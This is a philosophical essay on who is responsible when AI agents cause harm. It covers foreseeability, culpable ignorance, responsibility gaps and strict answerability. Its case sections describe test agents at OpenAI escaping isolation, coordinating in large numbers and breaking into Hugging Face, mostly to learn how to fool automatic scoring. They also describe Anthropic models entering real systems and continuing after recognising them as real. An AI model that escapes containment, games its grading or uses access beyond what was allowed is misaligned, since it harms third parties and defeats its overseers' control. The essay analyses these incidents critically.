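Pressure seldom excuses Dogwood completely, because companies can slow down, even though delay is expensive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, by that spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month, and it found problems in over 10% of those in use.

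### How specific must foresight be?

How foreseeable an accident seems almost always depends on how broadly one describes it. Anyone who has read about AI agents can foresee that an agent will sometimes misuse its access, but nobody can foresee that it will pay £4,000 to the wrong company on the second Tuesday in March because a supplier has changed its name. The victim of an accident will therefore prefer a broad description and the developer a narrow one.

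In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, Kiener considers a strict standard on which people must foresee a harm with some specificity to be responsible for it. Knowing that self-driving cars sometimes hit people would not be enough. He thinks AI makes this standard hard to meet. For example, an image-recognition network can base a single decision on more than 20 million numbers, too many for anyone to examine.

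Requiring too much or too little foresight has unacceptable consequences. If people had to predict an agent's exact steps to be blamed for what it did, they almost never would be, and the developer that understood its agent least would have the best excuse. If foreseeing harm in the broadest terms were enough, anyone who used an agent could be to blame for anything it did.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes several harms that people were arguably not negligent in failing to foresee. In one, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. The makers had consulted gerontologists and physical therapists. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists.

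Nobody could have predicted the effect of the lawnmower. But the makers could have predicted that a robot that adapts its own pressure might pull too hard, and a fixed limit on its force would have protected Tom whatever the cause. This suggests that a description of the harm is specific enough if foreseeing it would have led a careful person to take a precaution that would have prevented the harm. By this test, the makers did not need to foresee the effect of the lawnmower.

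The test is harder to apply to another of Porter's cases. Morgan, who is 17, uses a talking research assistant to write an essay on the Holocaust. The assistant moves from the Nuremberg trials to increasingly graphic accounts of medical experiments on children, and Morgan has flashbacks for weeks. The developers had worked hard to keep out racist and sexist language, but this didn't help because the assistant was drawing on academic sources. To protect Morgan, they needed to foresee that accurate material can traumatise a young user. It seems that people who build an essay-writing tool could foresee this, though such risks seem more obvious afterwards.

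Porter's own answer depends less on foresight. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she distinguishes harm that is attributable to a person from harm for which that person is to blame. She argues that a harm is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate the task to an autonomous system, even if they could not foresee or control what it did. In her view, they are also to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk to other people. The lifting robots' purpose probably does justify the risk, since they help the residents and spare the staff heavy work. A hospital could not justify giving an agent access to patient records so that it could write funnier birthday cards.

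One advantage of this is that a developer can't escape blame just by pointing out how strange the accident was. But foresight still seems to affect what people are to blame for. Suppose the birthday-card agent never opens a patient's record, but the computer it runs on overheats and starts a fire. The hospital's unjustified decision led to the fire, but the risk of fire was not what made the decision unjustified. It would be odd to blame the hospital for the fire on the grounds that it was careless about privacy.

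### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Porter's argument is a version of tracing, which uses a person's earlier choice to explain why they are to blame for a harm they could not control or foresee when it happened. The driver with epilepsy, for example, was to blame for injuring the cyclist because they set off knowing the risk. Tracing suits AI agents well because often nobody is watching when an agent does harm, but people chose earlier to give it access to the files and let it work unsupervised.

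The philosopher Manuel Vargas objects that people often cannot foresee the later harm when they make the earlier choice. In his best-known example, a teenager called Jeff notices that the jerks at his school are popular with girls, so he sets out to become a jerk and succeeds. Many years later, as a manager, he has to lay off some employees and does it with appalling rudeness, unaware that anything is wrong. Jeff seems to be to blame, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen how he would one day dismiss his staff.

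John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. The young Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and that was a good enough reason not to become one. A developer that rewards an agent for finishing tasks by any means is in a similar position. It can't know whose interests the agent will eventually override, but it has good enough reason to change the reward without knowing that.

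Vargas's objection is stronger when the earlier choice looked harmless however it was described. Suppose an engineer lets Elm's agent read a shared calendar so that it knows when payments are due. Two years later, another team starts writing passwords in the calendar, and the agent uses one to open an account it was not supposed to use. The harm would not have happened without the engineer's decision, but nothing she could have foreseen gave her a reason to refuse. If anyone is to blame, it is probably the people who wrote down the passwords, or managers who never reviewed what the agent could read.

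### Culpable ignorance

Tracing often leads back to somebody who didn't know about a danger because they never looked. Philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is culpable.

Gideon Rosen would excuse the most people. He argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant, which requires an earlier failure to find out. If they didn't realise that this failure was wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too, and so on. Blame therefore requires that someone at some point did what they knew they shouldn't, and Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that this happened. Suppose a deployer never read his agent's logs because he had mistaken the manual for advertising, thrown it away, and so didn't know he should read them. Rosen would excuse him unless he thought at some point that he ought to check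 them and still didn't. By the same reasoning, a company could avoid much blame by employing people who never think to check for problems.

George Sher denies that people have to know they are doing wrong to be responsible for it. In one of his cases, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. Problems at the school delay her, she forgets about the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is responsible even though she never decided to neglect the dog, because she failed to realise something she should have, and the failure came from her own attitudes and habits of mind. The idea extends fairly naturally to a company. If warnings get lost because of how its departments work, the company can't treat the loss as something that merely happened to it.

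Fernando Rudy-Hiller puts more weight on what the person was able to do. He holds that ignorance is culpable if the person should have known better and had the ability and a fair opportunity to do so. A bank with detailed logs and staff to read them has such an opportunity, while a sole trader whose agent keeps no logs may not. This is probably the most practical of the three views for AI agents, because outsiders can often establish what a company was able to check, whereas Rosen's view requires them to know what someone was thinking. Rudy-Hiller's view does not specify how much time and money a company must spend on checking before its opportunity counts as fair.

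### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. They escaped this isolation and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set their tasks and supervised the tests, so it was both developer and deployer. The case is therefore mainly about what one company should have foreseen rather than how to divide blame between companies.

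OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's chronology. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity disabled a piece of shared software. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the software, but the leaders of this work did not know about the agents' messages or how much they mattered. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and eventually ran programs on dozens of its servers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

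Much of this would have been very hard to predict. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested. Even someone who knew the outcome could misunderstand how it came about. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes five mistaken beliefs she held when she joined the independent investigation. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, but about 1,200 had been in contact and about 700 had worked together on the attack. She had also assumed that they wanted the answers to their tasks, but they had already found a way to get those, and most of the attackers wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had also said that the models were after the answers.

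Even without foreseeing these details, OpenAI could have seen that agents trained to attack computers might get online and attack someone. That risk was reason enough to watch the tests closely and stop them at the first sign of trouble. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve them, but they would still have been better than none.

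The tests also gave the agents a strong reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no known solution. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Developers had known about reward hacking for years, so OpenAI could expect that agents facing an apparently impossible task would look for a way around it.

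Porter would also ask whether the purpose of the tests justified the risk. OpenAI had deliberately removed some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous, which a responsible developer needs to know. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test. Removing such protections may be unavoidable when measuring a model's full abilities. Going without monitors was avoidable, however, because watching the agents need not have stopped them from showing what they could do.

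OpenAI's clearest fault was probably its decision to resume testing in July. Those who led the response to the 5 July incident did not know what another team had seen in May. Rosen would ask whether anyone had realised they ought to pass the warning on but didn't, and perhaps nobody had. Rudy-Hiller's view is more convincing here. A company shouldn't be able to avoid blame because one team didn't tell another, and OpenAI had the information, the experts to interpret it, and more than five weeks to bring them together.

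OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. It acknowledged that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident, and that with hindsight some of those warnings "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI is right to mention hindsight, because the warning in May, like the testers' unease about GPT-4o, may have been one of many, most of them false alarms. But an agent getting online when it is supposed to be isolated is an obvious sign of a problem.

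### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

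Some of these allegations support his claim better than others. Bonta points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but those warnings show only that it foresaw the attack under a very broad description. The 80 losses of control would be strong evidence if many of them came before July and OpenAI knew about them at the time, but much weaker if OpenAI discovered most of them afterwards. Timing matters in the same way for a separate incident that OpenAI described the day before it disclosed the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

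Bonta's best evidence comes from the weeks before the attack. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and OpenAI's own account of late May supports at least part of this. Managers who understood the signs and ignored them were reckless, but any who never heard about them were at most negligent.

The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says it found out through an alert from its own monitoring. On either account, it found out late. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

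OpenAI's reply does not directly address whether it should have foreseen the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also listed what the company had done since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. These steps may count in OpenAI's favour, but they came after the attack. If every major lab had identified the challenge beforehand, the attack was more foreseeable, which weakens OpenAI's excuse. In its first statement, OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented". That helps its case a little, although careful people sometimes expect a kind of accident that has never happened before.

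Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also seeking repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. In early December, the suit was less than three weeks old and its claims were still allegations. At least eight other states are also suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT users. The chief executive of Hugging Face, whose systems the agents attacked, said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which doesn't rule out carelessness.

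### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The instructions told the models they had no internet connection, but the test computers had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data and carried on even after recognising that the system was real. In a different incident, a newer model stopped when it realised this.

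The open connection surprised Anthropic, but a misconfigured connection is among the most predictable mistakes in computing, and a check before each test could have found it. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It also suspected two faults in the models themselves, both of which it had described in earlier reports: a tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. So Anthropic knew that its agents had these traits, and mainly did not foresee the setting in which they would matter.

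| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How agents got online | By exploiting unknown software flaws | Through a connection left open by mistake |
| Earlier warnings | One team saw forbidden internet access in late May | Published reports had described the models' faults |
| Monitoring of the tests | Reasoning monitors not running | Mostly automated checks of a sample afterwards |
| Who first noticed the intrusions | Hugging Face | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest |
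| Known extent | Dozens of servers at Hugging Face, and parts of OpenAI's own network | Systems at three organisations |

A third organisation, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it could claim to be surprised only by what the model did with it.

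California's suit names only OpenAI. This might be because OpenAI was more at fault, since it had a specific warning and resumed testing anyway. It might also be because its agents did more damage, and the victim was a well-known company that had already announced the attack. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't show which explanation is right, because both the fault and the outcome seem worse in OpenAI's case.

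OpenAI's agents were already getting online without permission in May, and the company carried on. If the repairs in early July had kept them offline, OpenAI would have made the same decision to resume testing, with the same gaps in its monitoring, but Hugging Face would have had nothing to report and Bonta would probably never have heard about it. The claims in his suit are mostly about OpenAI's conduct, such as testing without adequate safeguards and misleading the public, but the outcome seems to have determined whether anyone looked at that conduct.

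Luck also affected what each company could have known. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything, and Anthropic later learned from OpenAI's accident. If Anthropic had found the incident at once and published an account, OpenAI would have had a clear warning before its July tests.

Later developers will find it harder to say they were surprised. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's advice to companies, notes that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". If an agent escapes from a test in 2027, it may well use a flaw nobody has seen before. Even if its developer did not foresee that flaw, the developer will have had reason to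 expect an escape.

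## Can someone owe an answer for harm without being to blame?

Some agents will do harm even though everyone involved took proper care. Suppose the owner of the second shop had backed up her orders to a separate drive every night and given the agent only the access it needed, and the developer had tested it thoroughly. The agent deletes the wrong folder anyway, and the same night a burst pipe ruins the drive. Nobody seems to be to blame, but 300 customers still want someone to explain what happened to their orders.

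### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried about this kind of harm since at least 2004, when Matthias published *The responsibility gap*. The paper first describes how people usually assign responsibility for machines. An operator learns from a manual, even an unwritten one, what a machine will do, and can therefore control it. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

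Matthias argues that a machine that learns while in use fits neither pattern. In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do after months of learning. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control includes knowing the relevant facts. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over what a learning machine does, so he concludes that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it. He thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines and will therefore face more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

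The claim about control is weaker for current AI agents than for the lift. Matthias's machines change their own programs as they work. A current agent usually keeps the same weights after release, so its developer can test the model customers will use, although testing can't remove the element of chance in each session.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a stronger conclusion about autonomous weapons. He asks who would be responsible if one did something that would normally be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict the choices of a system they built to choose for itself. The commanding officer's orders don't determine those choices either, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the killing, so he concludes that armies should not use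 these weapons. This extra premise doesn't transfer easily to a shop's file agent, because few people think a shop may use software only if someone will be to blame for every lost file.

Critics of the gap reject different premises. Those who trace responsibility to an earlier choice, as with the driver who has epilepsy, deny that a person needs control at the moment of the harm. Danaher (2022) describes two other replies in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, much as a manager can be responsible for what an employee does. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap, because either we can trace the harm to a person, who is then responsible, or we can't, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible.

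Matthias says that holding a person responsible can mean expecting her to explain herself or directing attitudes such as resentment at her, and assumes that both require control. In a further reply, Kiener denies that a person must have control to be expected to explain herself.

### Strict answerability

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict answerability because, like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on fault. A person who took proper care can cite that to avoid blame, but still has to give an answer.

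The lorry driver meets both conditions, because he killed the child and all drivers have a duty to guard against collisions. He owes the parents an account of what he did and what care he took, and he should acknowledge his part in the death. His answer can be short if the facts are clear. Even parents who know he drove carefully are entitled to hear it from him. A passer-by might describe the accident in more detail, but has no conduct of their own to justify.

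The shop owner seems to meet the conditions too. Her decision to use the agent contributed to the loss, and anyone who takes customers' orders has a duty to look after those customers. That duty covers only certain kinds of harm, so it gives her no reason to answer for the injuries of a customer who fell off a bicycle on the way to complain.

Kiener's argument builds on a claim by the legal philosopher John Gardner that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, he has reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them another way, or at least apologise. Gardner calls this doing the next best thing, and the father has reason to do it even if he was right to stay at home.

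The lorry driver did everything that his duty to drive carefully required, so it is not obvious that he left any reason unmet. Kiener replies that the driver's precautions were meant to ensure that nobody got hurt, and they failed to do so. The driver should therefore do the next best thing. Whatever that is, he can't dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would wrong the parents again. He avoids this by accepting their right to an explanation and giving them one.

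Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but accepts that the argument is not conclusive. Susan Wolf's virtue of taking responsibility is a rival explanation, because it also accounts for why walking away would be appalling. But on Wolf's view, the driver gives more than justice requires, whereas Kiener thinks the parents have a right to an answer. Kiener seems right, because if the driver refused to speak to the parents, they could complain that he had wronged them, not just that he was ungenerous.

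However, Gardner's claim may imply that a faultless person owes more than the answer Kiener argues for. If the shop owner had reason to keep the orders safe, the next best thing is surely to send the customers their goods or return their money, which most of them would prefer to an explanation. Kiener allows that answering may be only part of the next best thing, but his argument doesn't show how much repair a faultless person owes.

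### Precautions, luck and unwatched email

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable for the death at all. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver neither approves of hitting pedestrians nor has any reason to drive differently in future. He adds that people are answerable only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver had no such chance because the accident was unforeseeable.

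Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that although the driver had no chance to avoid the child once he was on that road, he had earlier chances to take precautions against hitting anyone. Taking such precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against running people over.

Shoemaker could say that this makes the driver answerable for his precautions but not for the death. Another driver who had the same earlier chances and took the same care, but by luck hit nobody, has no death to answer for. Strict answerability therefore lets luck in results decide who has to answer for a harm. This is less troubling than letting luck decide who is to blame, because having to explain oneself doesn't count against a person morally. Even Zimmerman could probably accept it without giving up the control principle.

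Baum and colleagues apply the idea to an AI agent that manages email for the head of a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, too many for her to check one by one. It might forward an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or decline so many meetings that a student no longer gets supervision. She can't be expected to explain each message, but she can explain the rules she gave the agent and how she checked its work.

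She could answer the student in several ways. She might justify what the agent did by showing that the meetings were less urgent than her other commitments. She might offer an excuse, admitting that her rules should have protected supervision but explaining why she could not reasonably have seen the problem. She might also show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that her role didn't require her to guard against it. If none of these answers is true, she should acknowledge the harm and apologise. She owes the student an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting. People often can't explain a model's individual choices, and that would otherwise be a convenient reason not to answer.

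Baum and colleagues admit that luck affects how well she can answer, because her rules may or may not cover the situations that arise. They think she remains answerable either way. But she owes a student an answer for neglect only if the agent's pattern of declining meetings happened to affect one.

### Too many people to ask

Far more people contribute to an autonomous vehicle's behaviour than to a lorry's. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and users. They all have a general duty to guard against crashes, and most also have duties specific to their jobs. Testers, for instance, should try unusual conditions, and designers should make warnings clear.

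In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, killing someone. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener assumes that neither person was at fault. He thinks each is answerable for the whole crash, because nobody can divide a death into Carol's part and Dan's part. A small contribution might weaken a person's duty to answer, but doesn't remove it.

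In another version, Dan's settings make the car accelerate. If they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Kiener thinks that only Dan has to answer to the victims for the crash, because Carol's system didn't cause it. Carol is lucky, since her software was just as faulty as it would have been if it had caused the crash. She may still owe her employer an explanation of the fault.

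Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He sees a dilemma in this, because demanding an answer from everyone who contributed is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Singling people out seems less unjust when they are asked for an answer than when they are punished. A customer who phones the shop before contacting the developer doesn't treat the shop's owner unfairly, especially if the owner can pass on questions about how the agent works. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the most responsibility first.

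Whether this abundance closes the gap is less clear. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in blame from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and people's willingness to take responsibility. Strict answerability could fill both accountability gaps, but there would still be nobody to blame if Carol and Dan were both careful.

Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody thinks that anyone should be. He argues that a fair practice of answering for harm would leave no need for blame unless the answers revealed that somebody was at fault. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect disagreements like this one to an older dispute about how important attitudes such as resentment are to responsibility. Kiener's reply is less convincing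 for Sparrow's case than for the shop's. The shop's customers may need only an explanation and a refund, but the families of soldiers killed while surrendering may reasonably want more than an explanation.

### Taking responsibility

If too many people are answerable for a harm, it helps when one of them volunteers to answer for it. David Enoch thinks the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can and should make himself responsible by an act of will or a declaration. Kiener earlier defended a similar idea for autonomous weapons.

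The main objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility where none existed. If a stranger read about the lost orders, phoned the customers and declared himself responsible, they would be baffled. Kiener can reply that strict answerability implies the driver was already responsible in one sense. By taking responsibility, the driver gives others permission to hold him to account, so they no longer single him out arbitrarily. The stranger can't do this because he had no part in the loss.

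*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes a more limited version defended by Elinor Mason. Mason thinks people can take responsibility for biased behaviour that they did not fully control, but only if the behaviour was genuinely their own action. In her view, they have reason to do so because they value their relationship with the other person, not because morality requires it.

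Mason's limit raises the question of whether the shop owner deleted the orders. Kasar proposed in 2025 that harms by AI systems are people's unintentional actions, which would mean that the owner deleted the orders without meaning to. Similarly, someone who accidentally reverses over a neighbour's bicycle has broken it, and would be expected to apologise and offer to replace it. The parallel works fairly well when an agent carries out a request badly, since customers would say that the shop had deleted their orders. It works less well when the agent does something very different from its task. If an agent broke into another company during a routine test, it would be odd to say that the engineer who started the test had unintentionally broken in.

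A radiologist may have to rely on an AI system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends that people in such settings jointly take on the responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody. A harmed patient could then find someone to answer for the harm much sooner. But if taking responsibility is admirable and not required, the patient has no complaint when everyone declines. Strict answerability gives the patient a complaint against each person who contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it.

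### Explanation, apology and repair

These views require somewhat different things of the careful shop owner. Under strict answerability, she owes an explanation of what the agent deleted, why the shop can't restore it and what precautions she had taken. The developer owes an explanation of how it tested the agent. If the owner takes responsibility in Enoch's sense, she also becomes the person customers can keep asking until they have an answer. If she unintentionally deleted the orders herself, she should apologise for what she did, as the neighbour should for the bicycle, and try to repair the damage.

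In Kiener's examples, the victims know that something has happened to them. People harmed by an AI agent may not know, as was the case for two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. People can't demand an explanation of harm they don't know about, so a duty to answer is of little use to them unless it includes a duty to tell them.

The owner can apologize without admitting fault. She can truthfully say that she had backed up the orders and is sorry the shop lost them. To repair the harm, she might ask customers for their confirmation emails and rebuild the list from those. If that fails, the customers will want their money back. Kiener's conditions don't settle who should bear that cost, and Baum and colleagues also treat compensation as a separate question. In an ordinary sale, the owner would have to refund the customers anyway, because they paid for goods that never arrived.

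### Is the gap a problem at all?

Demirtas thinks the responsibility gap is old, inevitable and harmless. This fits his view that responsibility depends only on facts internal to a person. If he is right, nobody has ever been morally responsible for an outcome, whether a machine or a person produced it, so AI agents have not removed any responsibility that existed before. But anyone who thinks a murderer is responsible for the victim's death will need a different reason to think the gap is harmless.

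Independent evidence suggests that the responsibility gap is older than AI. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses gaps in governments and companies as well as in new technology. For example, a company might cause a disaster through a hundred small decisions, none of them bad enough to deserve much blame. Matthias describes a case without a learning machine, in which a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm, partly because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. In his view, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

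In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), Matthias says that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". In 2004 he described a different problem, in which the lift's manufacturer was not responsible because it lacked control. Someone who can ignore the rules may be fully responsible and still never face consequences.

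Whether the gap is harmless is harder to settle. Gogoshin argues that AI neither creates a significantly new gap nor makes an existing one significantly worse, because practices of blame were already flawed and the benefits people hope for from them don't depend on anyone deserving blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about the gap to say what would be bad about it. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He may be right about the word "gap", but Königs could ask the same question using another word.

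The example of the careful shop owner supports Königs's view. If her customers get their money back and an honest explanation, it is hard to see what they lose if nobody is to blame. This gap in blame becomes more harmful when companies can benefit from it. A developer that expects to escape blame for anything it could not predict has less reason to study its own agent, and its ignorance affects everyone who deploys or uses that agent. This danger would be serious even if such gaps had existed for centuries.

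Danaher goes further and thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where any decision leaves an important obligation unmet. A doctor may be able to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old patient, but not both, and may feel guilty whichever she chooses. If she handed the decision to a colleague, the colleague would have to live with it. A machine could make the choice without suffering for it. Danaher thinks this is an advantage of autonomous machines, but we get it only if we accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the choice.

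He doesn't claim that all gaps are good, and his argument covers few of the harms that AI agents cause. Choosing between an empty folder and a folder of customers' orders, for example, is not a tragic choice. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide that a machine will choose between patients, and a dead patient's family could reasonably ask the hospital to explain that decision. Using the machine could still spare doctors much of the guilt, since the hospital can explain its policy without making any one of them feel that she chose who died.

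### Companies, cheap apologies and scapegoats

Most developers and many deployers are companies, which probably cannot feel agent-regret, although the people who work there can. An engineer who trained the agent may feel it over a lost hospital record. A manager who joined the company a month later has no more reason to feel it than any other spectator, but she may have to explain the loss to the hospital because she now speaks for the company. A company can therefore be answerable without feeling anything, provided that it keeps records and someone has the authority to discuss them.

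The lorry driver's distress shows the parents that he takes the death seriously. A company's statement of regret is much weaker evidence that it does. Williams's insurance example suggests looking at what the company does after the harm. If it loses interest once its insurer has paid, it is treating the harm as a cost of doing business. If it goes on investigating and keeps the victims informed, it is at least behaving as someone with agent-regret would.

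Apologies can also be too easy to give. A developer whose agent seriously harms 100 people could send them all the same sympathetic letter with very little effort. An answer is worth more if the victims, or someone acting for them, can check it against logs and test results. Giving such an answer is also riskier for the developer, because the records may show that it was careless. A developer that fears this has an incentive to send the letter and withhold the logs.

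Gogoshin reports Daniel Dennett's view that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain more control and become less likely to have accidents in future. This could be true of companies too, but only if they change something as a result. If a developer has already apologised twice for the same fault, it can hardly claim the third time that it took every reasonable precaution.

Strict answerability creates a risk of scapegoats partly because it covers so many people. The employee who asked the agent to delete the photographs is answerable, as are the junior tester who approved the release and both of their managers. A company might blame one of them to satisfy angry customers. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who could no longer assign fault to the AI system often moved some of its share of the fault to the user. Taking responsibility could make this worse,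 because a manager could pressure an employee into volunteering.

Kiener's account gives the employee some protection because it ties people's duties to their position and expertise. She should have named the folder clearly, but she was not in charge of backups and didn't decide what the agent could delete. She can explain what she typed and why, and nobody should expect her to explain the rest. Her explanation doesn't reduce what the owner and the developer owe. If the shop offers only her explanation, the customers still don't know why the agent had permission to delete their orders.

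## How should responsibility be divided among developer, deployer and user?

Several people can each owe a customer a full answer for the same lost order, so nobody has to divide answers into shares, but blame seems different. Suppose that at another shop, the developer gave its agent too little training on unclear folder names, the owner let the agent delete anything, and the employee didn't copy the folder first. All three were careless, and the customers will want to know who was most at fault.

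Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying how responsible each member of a group is for something the group has clearly brought about. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI comes down either to this problem or to the question of whether a group can itself be a responsible agent. That seems right for the careless shop, because there is plenty of fault and it is hard to say how much belongs to whom.

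### Four grounds for division

One proposal is that whoever contributed more to the harm is more responsible for it. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) defend it in *Graded causation and moral responsibility* with a case in which ten units of a chemical are just enough to wipe out a species of fish. One company dumps nine units into the river and another dumps one. The fish would have survived if either company had dumped nothing, yet the company that dumped nine units seems more responsible. They conclude that responsibility is proportional to causal contribution if the companies are alike in other ways, such as what they knew. They measure contribution by how close an action comes to being enough for the harm by itself.

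Demirtas denies this. He rejects six measures of contribution, including how much an action raised the probability of the harm. Suppose a murderer gives one victim a poison that kills 65% of the time and another a poison that kills 95% of the time, and both die. By this measure he contributed less to the first death, but it would be strange to think him less responsible for it.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reply that such cases show only that some measures of causation are wrong for this purpose. They may be right, but a measure chosen because it matches our judgements about responsibility won't help much when those judgements conflict. AI agents also raise a practical difficulty. We can compare nine units of a chemical with one, but there is no obvious unit for comparing a gap in training with a careless permission. Talbert (2024) would avoid the comparison. He argues in *Blameworthiness and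 Causal Outcomes* that blameworthiness doesn't depend on causal relations to outcomes, whether or not responsibility does.

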